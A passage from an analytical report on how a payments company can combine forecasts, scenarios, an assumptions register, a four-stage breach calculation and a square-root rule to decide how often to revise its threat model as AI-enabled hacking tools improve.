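The evidence most awkward for scenario planners comes from an exercise in Tetlock's book. He asked experts on Canada whether the country would break up, at a time when Quebec was considering independence, and their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. He then had them divide the future into many specific branches, with different combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility, and give each branch a probability. Collins reports that the totals now averaged 158%, and 209% among the foxes, who were otherwise the better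 forecasters.

Econlib (2006) describes the same exercise and a similar one on the Japanese economy, and adds that the experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened. The foxes who specialised in the subject did worst. According to Collins, forcing the probabilities to total 100% afterwards still left the foxes no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

The payments company could easily make the same mistake. Its security team might estimate a 20% chance that criminals get a much better tool by spring. If asked separately about a stolen model, a new open-weight release, a way past a developer's safeguards and a criminal service that rents out access, the team might give each 10%, because each sounds quite possible. If only one of these can come first, the estimates add up to 40%, even though the team has learned nothing new. A detailed story also feels more likely than a vague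 one, even when it is less likely. A story that needs three events in a row, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, has only a 34% chance of coming true.

Mellers and colleagues found more support for scenarios. Their team took part in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In the tournament's first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, the team randomly assigned people to three groups. One group spent about 45 minutes learning to imagine more futures and use decision trees. Another spent the same time learning to reason about probability by looking for comparable past cases, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence. The third had no training. The probability group made the most accurate forecasts, and the scenario group beat the untrained one, but the differences were small. Among people who worked alone, the average Brier score in the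 middle of the period when a question was open was 0.36 with probability training and 0.40 with scenario training or no training, though scenario training helped a little in the first and last weeks.

These findings may not conflict. The scenario training warned people against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100% and against predicting too much change. Tetlock's experts saw the branches first and got a chance to correct the total afterwards. Imagining more futures is plausibly harmless, or mildly useful, for people who already know how it distorts their probabilities. But the two studies used different people and questions, so this is a guess.

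Shell's planners could also object that they used scenarios to help managers make better decisions, not to produce probabilities, and that neither study measured decisions. The evidence that scenarios improve decisions is mostly anecdotal and comes largely from Shell. Even there, scenarios often failed to change strategy. Arie de Geus's team audited these failures in the early 1980s and mainly blamed how managers made decisions after reading the scenarios.

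The best reason to use scenarios anyway is that prediction fails where planners most need it. *Limits of Prediction*, an article on the CIA's website, argues that intelligence analysts do quite well when they project present trends forward in a straight line. But it compares even the most seasoned analysts to people throwing darts when they try to predict a break from the norm or a wholly new development. Even if the payments company can't get a reliable probability for a jump, it can use scenarios to work out beforehand how the jump would affect it.

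### How good are forecasts?

Tetlock's experts averaged 12 years' experience but barely beat a strategy of giving every outcome equal odds. They did much better than a group of students, but simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue beat them, and more elaborate statistical models did better still. This is a good reason for the payments company to prefer a fitted curve such as AISI's to a meeting of specialists who each give a forecast.

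People can improve on those experts with practice and the right arrangements. In the tournament's second year, Mellers and colleagues put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year into teams together. Here are the average Brier scores that year for questions open at least a month:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
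| In teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Top forecasters, in teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The best forecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained people were in the last, when much more news was available. Scoblic and Tetlock also write that the top performers scored 30% better than CIA analysts who had classified information. IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters?* (2023), a review from a US think tank, says only that the top performers "were said" to have beaten the analysts.

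The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so these results apply to forecasts about a quarter ahead. Accuracy drops further out, and Scoblic and Tetlock say that beyond three to five years even the best forecasters do little better than guess. That limit depends on the subject. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) covers questions from 1988 and 1997 about borders and nuclear powers, the last of which could not be scored until 2022. Accuracy fell faster on topics where experts had no advantage even at short range. Borders rarely move, whereas attackers' tools may double in capability several times in a year, so the payments company should expect its forecasts to become unreliable much sooner than forecasts about borders.

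Few forecasts of AI progress can yet be checked against outcomes, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, lists as one of the field's main weaknesses. The review also reports that long-range forecasts are unstable. Between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Rewording the same question can shift the answer by ten to 15 years. Those surveys concern general AI decades away rather than near-term hacking tools. The review finds more predictive value in steadier quantities such as spending and computing power.

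Forecasters also seem to have underestimated AI progress at short range. Cotra admitted in March to underestimating AI capabilities, and both of AISI's trends turned out too slow. These few cases are not a scored record, but they give the company some reason to distrust the low end of a forecast range more than the high end.

Accurate forecasts also help little if nobody uses them. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking*, a proposal for US foreign policy, cites a study which found that policymakers had essentially ignored the results of two government forecasting efforts. Sarma and colleagues suggest this happens because a manager who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether any particular action would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions instead. The payments company might ask how likely a theft of over $1 million is next year if it requires a second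 approval for large transfers, and how likely it is if it doesn't.

### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock think scenarios cover so much that a planner can't tell what to do, while a single forecast covers too little. They propose writing scenarios first and then attaching a cluster of short-term questions to each, chosen so that the answers show which future is on its way. One of their examples starts with four RAND scenarios for China in 2050. The questions for "Triumphant China" include whether China's economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023 and whether it will control a particular disputed island by the end of 2020.

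In November 2025, for example, the payments company might have given the slow scenario a 20% chance, the trend 60% and the jump 20% (these numbers are invented). It would then have asked whether any model would complete a full cyber range by the end of April, and judged how likely that was in each scenario.

| Scenario | Chance in November | Chance of a yes in this scenario | Chance after a yes | Chance after a no |
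|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20% | 5% | 3% | 27% |
| Trend | 60% | 20% | 41% | 68% |
| Jump | 20% | 80% | 55% | 6% |

To get the last two columns, the company multiplies each scenario's chance by how likely the answer was in that scenario, then scales the results to add up to 100%. For the jump scenario and a yes answer, the product is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The products for all three scenarios add up to 0.29, and 0.16 / 0.29 is 55%. A model did complete a range in April, so the company would have raised the jump's chance from 20% to 55%, making it the most likely of the three scenarios.

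The company can also update its forecast before the answer is known. Its November figures imply a 29% chance of a yes. If good forecasters raised that to 50% in February, the chance of the jump would rise from 20% to about 30%. Scoblic and Tetlock see this early updating as the main advantage over an ordinary list of warning signs, which is of no use until one of the signs appears.

A forecasting question helps only if its answer depends on what distinguishes the scenarios. In Epoch AI's data, serious software flaws recorded by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase may reflect a jump in AI's ability to find flaws, or it may reflect more spending on the search. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for that search, and Epoch AI couldn't rule out that earlier models would have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.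 A question about the number of flaws would therefore have resolved yes without showing which scenario the company was in. Several questions about one model's test results are also nearly the same question, so a team that counts each as separate evidence will become overconfident.

Two groups have tried to combine scenarios and forecasts in practice. CSET's *Future Indices* describes a simplified version, run on the forecasting platform Foretell, that selects measurable quantities relevant to a scenario and combines the forecasts for them. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026) describes a joint method from RAND and the forecasting company Metaculus that breaks each scenario into drivers and then into observable signals, turns the signals into questions, and keeps the questions whose answers would be most useful to the decision. As the forecasts change, the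 method feeds the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios, and a surprising answer prompts a review of the assumptions. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) also presents forecasting as an addition to scenario planning rather than a replacement. These papers describe methods, so they don't settle whether combining forecasts and scenarios produces better decisions than using either alone.

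Sarma and colleagues favour scenarios more strongly. They advise decision-makers to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". In this view, a forecast helps planners decide which futures to consider. They then prepare for those that are plausible, serious and not yet covered, without waiting for agreement on how likely they are, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. Sarma and colleagues also recommend naming in advance the evidence that would overturn an assumption. Their review synthesises other people's work and does not test the advice. Language models drafted most of its text, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.

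This advice suits a government better than a payments company. Governments keep staff to plan for wars that may never come, but the company has one security budget and faces far more plausible disasters than that budget can cover. It can consider all of them, but it needs at least a rough probability for each to decide which ones to spend money on.

### Which tool for which decision

The payments company should use a point forecast, with its range, where a mistake would do little harm and the next revision will correct it. The main example is choosing the date of that revision. If the company plans on a doubling time of 4.7 months and the true figure is four, it revises a little late and adjusts. A scenario would add little here, because the company needs a number to set the date.

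A team looking for weak points in its threat model should use scenarios, without probabilities at first. For each important assumption, the team asks whether it would still hold after a jump in AI capabilities. At this stage, a low probability would only tempt people to stop examining a scenario, and considering one takes a meeting but no dedicated funding.

When protecting against a scenario has a significant cost, the company needs both a point forecast and the scenario. Suppose it could build a second-approval control now and leave it switched off, for an extra $10,000. If a gap in some developer's safeguards let a jump in AI capabilities reach criminals at once, the November threat model would be two doublings out of date. At $10,000 a month for each doubling, the company would lose $20,000 a month. Without the control ready, it would need one month for a full revision and two more to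 install the defence, so it would lose $60,000 in total. If the control prevents all of that loss, building it early is worthwhile when the chance of such a jump is above $10,000 / $60,000, or about 17%.

A team should build the control if it puts the chance at 30%, and leave it for later if it puts the chance at 5%. Two people who estimate 30% and 60% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both estimates justify building it. The company should focus its forecasting on scenarios whose probability is close to the break-even point, where a better estimate could change the decision. If nobody can say whether the chance is nearer 5% or 30%, building the control is the better choice, because an unnecessary control wastes $10,000 and a missing one could cost $60,000.

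## Building a threat model that includes the next capability steps

Scenarios can show the payments company where its threat model is weak only if the team knows what the threat model takes for granted. Much of that is probably unwritten. Whoever decided to install security fixes once a month, for example, may have left years ago without recording why. The team can write these assumptions down and prepare for their failure in five steps:

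1. List the assumptions that depend on what attackers can do.
2. Record the evidence for each one and the team's confidence in it.
3. Name the observation that would overturn it.
4. Write versions of the threat model for one and two capability step-ups ahead.
5. Mark the defences that work in every version.

Much of this procedure follows a planning method that RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War.

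### Assumption-based planning

The Army used to plan for the distant future by extending current trends. Dewar, Builder and colleagues argue in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993) that trends lose predictive power when the future is very uncertain. They instead start from the existing plan and ask which of its assumptions could fail.

In assumption-based planning, an assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly without it. It is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the planning period. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* replaces "important" with "load-bearing" and gives the example of a dinner for two. The assumption that the other person can come is always load-bearing, because the plan fails without them. It is quite vulnerable on a first date but fairly safe on a spouse's birthday.

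Planners look for signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. A *signpost* is an event or threshold that shows an assumption is getting weaker, such as a forecast of rain before a dinner on the patio. A *shaping action* tries to keep the assumption true, such as repairing an unreliable car before driving to dinner. A *hedging action* prepares for the assumption to fail, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car.

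The payments company can't stop AI models from improving, but it can take shaping actions. It believes that intruders rarely get from an office computer to the payment system. Whether that stays true depends on the company's network as well as on the intruders' tools, so the company could separate office computers from the payment system more strictly. Building a second-approval control and leaving it switched off is a hedging action.

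Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for statements in the plan that reflect a choice, then asking what would make that choice the right one. "We will stress offensive operations" reflects a choice because an army could reasonably do otherwise, whereas no army would aim for the opposite of "We will produce the highest quality soldiers." By the same test, the payments company's plan reflects a choice where it says "we install fixes once a month" but not where it says "we take security seriously."

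When Dewar and colleagues at RAND tried the method on a draft Army concept, they and the concept's writers agreed on 23 assumptions. Eight were implicit, including that American long-range weapons would work. To find events that might break the assumptions, the team asked 16 analysts and officers to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. Their questions showed which changes they thought mattered. The payments company could run the same exercise by asking its staff to imagine coming back from two years' leave.

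There is little evidence that the method prevents losses. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and they judge theirs a success because planners found it useful. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 seemed to assume that the economy would keep booming. Its head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Still, listing assumptions takes only a few meetings, and a company needs the list anyway to recognise a step-up in AI capabilities.

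### The assumptions register

Jackson and colleagues describe a similar record for AI risk models. It would list the assumptions behind each figure, with evidence and confidence levels, so that the people maintaining the model could see which ones new information threatens. The payments company's register might begin like this, with invented figures:

| Assumption | Evidence | Chance it holds for a year | What would overturn it |
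|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers make about 50 serious attempts a year | Last year's logs | 50% | 25 attempts in one quarter |
| Three attempts in ten get into the network | 15 of last year's 50 attempts | 80% | More than half get in over six months |
| One intruder in five reaches the payment system, because criminals' tools can't do an eight-hour intrusion task unaided | Tests of open-weight models released up to June 2026 | 20% | An open-weight model matches the April 2026 models on a cyber range |
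| One in five of those gains the right to make transfers, because outsiders don't know the company's software | One of five hired testers succeeded | 70% | Testers using an AI agent succeed in most attempts |
| Staff stop three bad transfers in four | Nine of 12 practice drills | 80% | Staff miss half the transfers in the next 12 drills |

Each entry also needs a date. The probabilities cover a fixed period because, as Dewar and colleagues point out, every assumption is vulnerable if planners look far enough ahead.

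The third column has percentages because words such as "fairly confident" are hard to check later. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about forecasts that risk will rise "significantly". If the team gives each of ten assumptions an 80% chance of holding for the year, about two should fail, and if six fail, the team is overconfident.

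An observation in the last column has to be unambiguous, like a forecasting question. One of the Army's assumptions was that the United States would remain the world's main peacekeeper. Dewar and colleagues found that neither one United Nations intervention nor several would settle whether this had changed. "Attackers seem more skilled" is also ambiguous. A count of 25 attempts in a quarter is much clearer, because the usual number is 12 or 13 and luck alone would almost never double it. But the company must keep counting in the same way, because a better alarm system would also raise the number.

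If the list gets too long, Dewar and colleagues would rank assumptions by risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its chance of failing. The eight-hour assumption ranks first here. The team gives it only a 20% chance of lasting the year, since criminals may already have tools at the April level.

### Versions one and two steps ahead

Five assumptions can fail in 31 combinations, and ten can fail in 1,023. Dewar and colleagues avoid checking every combination by examining each failure separately, unless a combination clearly needs attention. Failures caused by capability step-ups do need to be examined together, because AI capabilities tend to rise together and one step-up can break several assumptions at once.

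The payments company can therefore group the assumptions by the step-up that would break them. Each version describes what criminals' tools can do, without a date:

- **Today:** the register is correct.
- **One step ahead:** criminals' tools can do an eight-hour intrusion task unaided. Each group can attack more companies, and more intruders reach the payment system.
- **Two steps ahead:** the tools can also work out unfamiliar business software, so more intruders gain the right to make transfers.

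The company needs the second version because one release can skip a step, as Mythos Preview's estimated gain of more than two doublings suggests. A third version would probably add little, since the company should have revised the whole threat model by then.

The one-step version may already describe December 2026, so the team should choose defences as if it did.

### The four-stage breach calculation

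The register replaces the company's earlier three-stage estimate with four stages: getting in, reaching the payment system, gaining the right to make transfers, and sending money out before anyone stops it. The expected number of breaches a year is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the success rate at each stage. Today that is 50 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15, or about one breach every seven years.

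| Version | Attempts | Get in | Reach payment system | Gain transfer rights | Send money out | Breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| One step ahead | 100 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Two steps ahead | 100 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Two steps ahead, with second approval | 100 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.6 |

The first step doubles both the attempts and the second rate, so breaches rise fourfold, to 0.6 a year. The second step doubles the third rate, so breaches double to 1.2 a year. If a second approval on large transfers halves the last rate, breaches fall back to 0.6 a year, which is still four times today's figure. The company would need two more defences that each halve breaches to get back to 0.15.

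If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 14% today, 45% after one step and 70% after two. A breach is therefore not certain after two steps, even though the expected number is 1.2.

These figures roughly fit the company's staleness cost. If an average breach costs $270,000, the first step adds 0.45 breaches a year, or about $10,000 a month, and the second adds 0.6 breaches a year, or about $13,500 a month. So if each step takes one doubling, a flat $10,000 per doubling is a little low for the later doublings.

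#### Which assumption matters most

The calculation multiplies the figures together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The figures differ in how far they can rise. A success rate can't go above 1, so the company can work out the worst case for each stage by setting that stage's success rate to 1 and leaving everything else at today's level.

| Assumption | Today | Highest possible | Breaches a year at that level |
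|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 | no fixed limit | no fixed limit |
| Get in | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reach payment system | 0.2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Gain transfer rights | 0.2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Send money out | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |

The number of attempts matters most because it is the only figure with no upper limit. If cheap AI agents raised it to 500 a year, with each attempt no more likely to succeed than before, the company could expect 1.5 breaches a year, which is worse than the two-step version.

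The number of attempts is also the kind of figure that experts find hardest to estimate. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one type of attack. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about success rates. Across nine types of attack, though, no single factor explained most of the increase in risk. The payments company should watch the number of attempts most closely, but it can't ignore the four rates.

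#### Defences that work in every version

Suppose the company can afford one new defence. Staff could review the night's alarms every morning, which would halve the second rate today because intruders usually need days to reach the payment system. But if criminals' tools can get there in one night, the review comes too late to help. The company could instead require the second approval, which the team expects to halve the last rate in every version.

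| Version | No new defence | Morning review | Second approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| One step ahead | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Two steps ahead | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A team that looked only at today's version would see no difference between the second approval and the morning review. Across all three versions, the second approval is clearly better for the same price. The team should record that it works in every version, and note the step at which the morning review fails. A defence that fails after one step may still be worth having if it is cheap and quick to set up, but the company shouldn't rely on it for next year.

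### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation can be far too low if success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. Suppose half of all attempts come from groups with strong tools, whose success rates are 1.5 times the average at every stage. The other half come from groups with weak tools, whose rates are half the average. The average rates remain 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.25, but the strong groups' 25 attempts produce 25 × 0.45 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.375 = 0.38 breaches a year, and the weak groups add less than 0.01. The true figure is about 2.6 times the 0.15 that the company calculated.

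The payments company could avoid this error by measuring each rate only among attackers who passed the stage before, which is how Murray and colleagues define their probabilities. In this example, three-quarters of the attackers who get in have strong tools, so the second rate among those who get in is 0.25 instead of 0.2. The company can't easily measure rates this way, because its evidence comes from logs for one stage, hired testers for another and staff drills for a third. The testers may resemble criminals who fail at the first stage at least as much as those who reach the stage being tested.

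Attackers also adapt. After the company adds a second approval, criminals may go after card data, which the approval doesn't protect. They may also try more often when attacks become profitable. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although the two probably rise together. If attempts double in the two-step version after the company adds the second approval, breaches go from 0.6 back to 1.2.

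The calculation covers one asset and one route, so it probably gives a lower bound on the company's total risk. It also treats all breaches as equally costly. AI might help criminals steal more per breach, and a few very large thefts could account for most of the losses.

### Scenario-based risk estimation

Jackson and colleagues compare two more elaborate designs for AI risk models. One is scenario-based risk estimation, which is Murray and colleagues' method. Its scenarios are detailed types of attack, such as ransomware from a criminal group, not the alternative futures used in scenario planning.

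The method starts from combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. Murray and colleagues' cyber categories give 560 combinations, from which modellers select a few plausible and representative ones. For each, they multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The payments company's figure of 50 attempts combines the first two factors. Separating them would help, because AI may both attract new criminals and let existing ones work faster.

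The modellers then estimate every factor as if attackers had no AI, using past incidents where they can. To add the effect of AI, they choose a benchmark that resembles a given stage. They ask experts how likely attackers would be to succeed at that stage with a model that could reliably solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. The experts answer for about five tasks of rising difficulty. They estimate alone, discuss their answers and then revise them, giving a best guess and a range each time. A computer draws thousands of values from those ranges to produce a range for the total risk.

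This makes a capability step-up easy to include, as long as the benchmark can measure it. Suppose the payments company's experts put the second rate at 0.2 if criminals' tools can manage two-hour tasks and at 0.4 if they can manage eight-hour ones. If a new open-weight model manages four-hour tasks, the company can estimate the rate at about 0.3, because four hours is one doubling from both two and eight. The company doesn't have to consult the experts again until models solve the benchmark's hardest task. Models reached that point on AISI's narrow tasks in April, so a company that had used those tasks would have needed a new benchmark just when the step arrived.

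Collecting the estimates is difficult because a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and cybercrime well enough. Murray and colleagues also tried using AI models in place of human experts. The models' estimates of success rates were close to the experts' estimates, but the models often predicted smaller increases in quantities, which the experts had also disagreed with one another about.

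The results so far are tentative. Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems of the time raised the risk in seven of the nine types of attack they modelled, but they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. To check the process, the researchers secretly changed three of 12 probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that experts can spot implausible numbers, but it comes from one reviewer and doesn't show that the original numbers were right.

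### Bayesian networks

The other design is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show what influences what. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using one to judge when an AI model's cyber risk becomes intolerable. Each quantity, or node, has a few possible states. In the paper's example on phishing (messages that trick people into giving access or information), one node is the increase in phishing caused by AI, which has four levels. The probability of each level may depend on other nodes, such as how easily criminals can get suitable AI tools and how well existing filters work.

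The groups with strong and weak tools can be represented as a very small network, in which one node, the strength of the attacker's tools, has arrows to all four stages. Before an attack, the chance that the tools are strong is 50%. If the company sees an intruder get in, that chance rises to 75%, and the expected success rate at the next stage rises from 0.2 to 0.25. The network updates every connected node automatically in this way. The company can also use it to infer the likely causes of a breach, or to estimate how many breaches it would expect a year if every group had strong tools, which is 0.76.

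A network can combine many kinds of data, including test results, reports of real attacks and expert opinion. Where data are scarce, modellers can count an expert's estimate as a set number of observations, using more for a more confident expert. Real data then gradually outweigh the opinion. If the company counts a tester's estimate of 20% as two successes in ten observations, then sees six successes in ten real cases, the new estimate is eight in 20, or 40%.

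When a capability step makes existing tools stronger, the team changes one node in the network and the estimates for every stage update. A step that creates a new route of attack is harder to model, because someone has to add nodes and arrows and estimate new probabilities. Jackson and colleagues warn that the network's structure needs regular review as well as its numbers, and that maintaining a network takes dedicated effort.

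Large networks also need many estimates. A node that depends on five others, each with two states, needs probabilities for 32 combinations, and one that depends on ten needs them for 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't show attackers responding to a defence and defenders responding in turn. The phishing example shows how to break a threat into nodes but doesn't test whether the resulting network predicts anything.

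The two designs overlap, since Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates, and differ mainly in emphasis. Their scenario-based estimation describes particular attacks in detail and links them to benchmarks, which suits a company that wants to know which stage to defend. The network that Jackson and colleagues propose focuses more on how causes affect one another, which matters more when one improvement changes many stages at once.

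### False precision and several simple models

Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues doubted that more detail is worthwhile when the data are so poor. A detailed model may seem more accurate than it is, because its results depend heavily on guesses. Even the payments company's small calculation has this problem. Its last rate, 0.25, comes from only three failures in 12 drills, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.57. Even if the other figures were exact, that range would put today's expected breaches anywhere from 0.03 to 0.34 a year.

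According to Murray and colleagues, splitting an attack into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate and shows which one holds attackers back. But they warn that experts may picture different attacks when they estimate the steps, so the combined figure may not describe any attack that could happen. They advise against splitting a step when data already exist on its outcome. For example, the payments company can see from its logs how many attempts get in, so it doesn't need to estimate each way in separately.

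Jackson and colleagues report growing agreement at the workshop on building several simple models instead and comparing them. If models with different assumptions rank the defences in the same order, the company can act on the ranking even if the models predict different numbers of breaches. If the rankings differ, the team knows which assumption to investigate.

The payments company has two models, the plain four-stage calculation and the version with strong and weak groups. They estimate 0.15 and 0.38 breaches a year today, but in both a second approval halves the number. They give different results for a defence that stops every weak group at the second stage and no strong ones. This defence lowers the average success rate at that stage from 0.2 to 0.15, so the plain calculation shows 25% fewer breaches. The version with strong and weak groups shows only 1% fewer, because weak groups hardly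 ever succeed anyway. Before buying this defence, the company should find out how much its attackers differ in skill.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share inputs. Both of the company's models use the same 12 drills, and Murray and colleagues note that two methods that agree can both be wrong. Weather forecasters can average their models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. A company that expects one breach every seven years has no such record of predictions, so it is better off comparing its models than averaging them.

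A payments company of this size probably doesn't need either full design. It can keep the four-stage calculation in a spreadsheet, with one column for each version and a second copy that separates strong groups from weak ones. Any money for expert estimates should go toward the number of attempts and the second rate, the two inputs that the next capability step is most likely to change.

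## Calculating how often to revise

The payments company has to weigh the cost of each revision against the cost of relying on an outdated threat model, which builds up between revisions. A short formula gives the revision interval with the lowest total cost.

### The square-root rule

Let C be the cost of one revision and L the extra loss for each month the threat model is one doubling out of date. The doubling time is d months and the revision interval is T months. Suppose for now that each revision brings the threat model fully up to date, that attackers' tools improve smoothly, and that being two doublings behind causes twice the loss of being one behind.

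The company pays C once every T months, which comes to C/T a month. The staleness cost is zero just after a revision. After t months, the threat model is t/d doublings out of date and costs Lt/d a month. This loss rises in a straight line until it reaches LT/d just before the next revision, so its average is half of that. In total:

average monthly cost = C/T + LT/(2d)

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The product of the two terms is always CL/(2d), whatever T is, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting C/T equal to LT/(2d) gives T² = 2Cd/L, so the cheapest interval is:

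T = √(2Cd/L)

For the payments company, a full revision costs $60,000 and L is $10,000. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, T is √(2 × 60,000 × 4.7 / 10,000) = √56.4, or 7.5 months. The company then spends about $8,000 a month on revisions and loses about the same amount to staleness.

| Doubling time | Full revision every | Partial revision every |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 9.8 months | 4.0 months |
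| 4.7 months | 7.5 months | 3.1 months |
| 2.9 months | 5.9 months | 2.4 months |

The last row is worth checking because the 4.7-month estimate predates the April 2026 models, and AISI has reported rapid progress since then.

At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the formula gives a total cost of about $6,500 a month for partial revisions, compared with $16,000 for full ones. But it assumes that a revision closes the whole gap, and a partial revision closes only the part that the team already knows to look at. The rest of the threat model grows more outdated until somebody does a full revision.

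Because d is under a square root, halving the doubling time shortens the interval by only about 30%. If d falls from eight months to four, for example, T falls from 9.8 months to 6.9. The staleness cost and the spending on revisions then both rise by about 41%. This is cheaper than halving the interval, which would keep the staleness cost at its old level but double the spending on revisions.

The total cost also changes little near the best interval. A company that still used the eight-month doubling time would revise every 9.8 months instead of every 7.5 and pay only about $600 a month more than necessary.

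The formula leaves out the three months needed for a full revision and a new defence. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, this delay costs another $6,400 a month. That cost is the same for every T, so it doesn't change the best interval. The company can reduce it only by working faster or by preparing for the next capability step in advance.

### When the loss grows with capability

The loss may rise faster than linearly. Attackers' tools can manage tasks 2^(t/d) times as long t months after a revision. If the loss is proportional to the increase in task length, it equals L(2^(t/d) − 1) a month, which is zero just after a revision.

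| Doublings out of date | Straight-line loss a month | Growing loss a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5,000 | $4,100 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 3 | $30,000 | $70,000 |

The company's own breach calculation falls between the two. If each capability step takes one doubling, the calculated extra loss is about $10,000 a month after one step and $23,500 after two.

To find the average monthly cost, the company adds up the loss over the interval, adds C and divides by T:

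average monthly cost = [C + (Ld / ln 2)(2^(T/d) − 1)] / T − L

No simple formula gives the best T, but trying different values in a spreadsheet will find it. The best time to revise is when the current monthly loss reaches the average monthly cost since the last revision, including the cost of the revision itself. At that point, waiting longer stops lowering the average and starts raising it. The same is true of the straight-line version.

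With the growing loss, a full revision is due every 9.0 months if the doubling time is eight months, every 6.5 months if it is 4.7 months, and every 4.8 months if it is 2.9 months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, partial revisions are still due about every 3.1 months, because the two kinds of loss differ little within the first doubling. Halving the doubling time from eight months to four now shortens the full-revision interval by 35%.

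The bigger difference is in the cost of being late. These are the average monthly costs of full revisions at a doubling time of 4.7 months:

| Revision interval | Straight-line loss | Growing loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $23,200 | $22,600 |
| 6 months | $16,400 | $16,100 |
| 9 months | $16,200 | $17,500 |
| 12 months | $17,800 | $22,500 |
| 18 months | $22,500 | $43,100 |

A company that doesn't know which kind of loss it faces should choose an interval nearer six months than nine, because six months is close to the best in both columns.

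The three-month delay before a new defence works also matters more here, because the loss starts at a higher level and then grows. Including the delay shortens the best interval from 6.5 months to 5.5.

### When C or L is wrong

The company can estimate C from invoices and staff time. L is much less certain because it depends on the chance of a theft that has never happened and on rough inputs such as the 12 practice drills. The estimate of L could easily be off by a factor of four.

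Such an error changes the straight-line interval by a factor of two. The table shows full-revision intervals at a doubling time of 4.7 months:

| True figures | Straight-line loss | Growing loss |
|---|---|---|
| L is $40,000, or C is $15,000 | 3.8 months | 3.7 months |
| L is $10,000 and C is $60,000 | 7.5 months | 6.5 months |
| L is $2,500, or C is $240,000 | 15.0 months | 10.5 months |

The best interval varies a lot with L, but choosing the wrong one raises the cost only modestly. If L is really $40,000 and the company revises every 7.5 months, it pays $40,000 a month instead of the $32,000 it would pay at the best interval. If L is really $2,500, it pays $10,000 a month instead of $8,000. Both mistakes add 25%, but underestimating L wastes four times as much money as overestimating it, which is another reason to choose the shorter interval when in doubt.

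Errors in C and L can also cancel out or compound. If both figures are four times too high, the interval is still right. If C is four times too high and L is four times too low, the company waits four times as long as it should between revisions and pays about 2.1 times the minimum.

Shops use the same formula to decide how much stock to order at once, an amount called the economic order quantity (EOQ). A larger order saves on delivery but costs more to store. *Sensitivity of the EOQ Model to Parameter Estimates* found that the cost of uncertainty grows only with the fourth root of the uncertainty in the inputs. For example, if a company knows only that L is between $2,500 and $40,000, a 16-fold range, the fourth root is two. If it plans on $10,000, its interval will be between half and twice what it should be.

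### The same rule in other fields

Engineers, economists and security researchers have studied when to pay to check something that changes unobserved, but none of the works below is about revising threat models. The square root comes from this literature. The staleness cost, the growing-loss version and the payments company's intervals are illustrations, not published findings.

#### Inspecting equipment that fails silently

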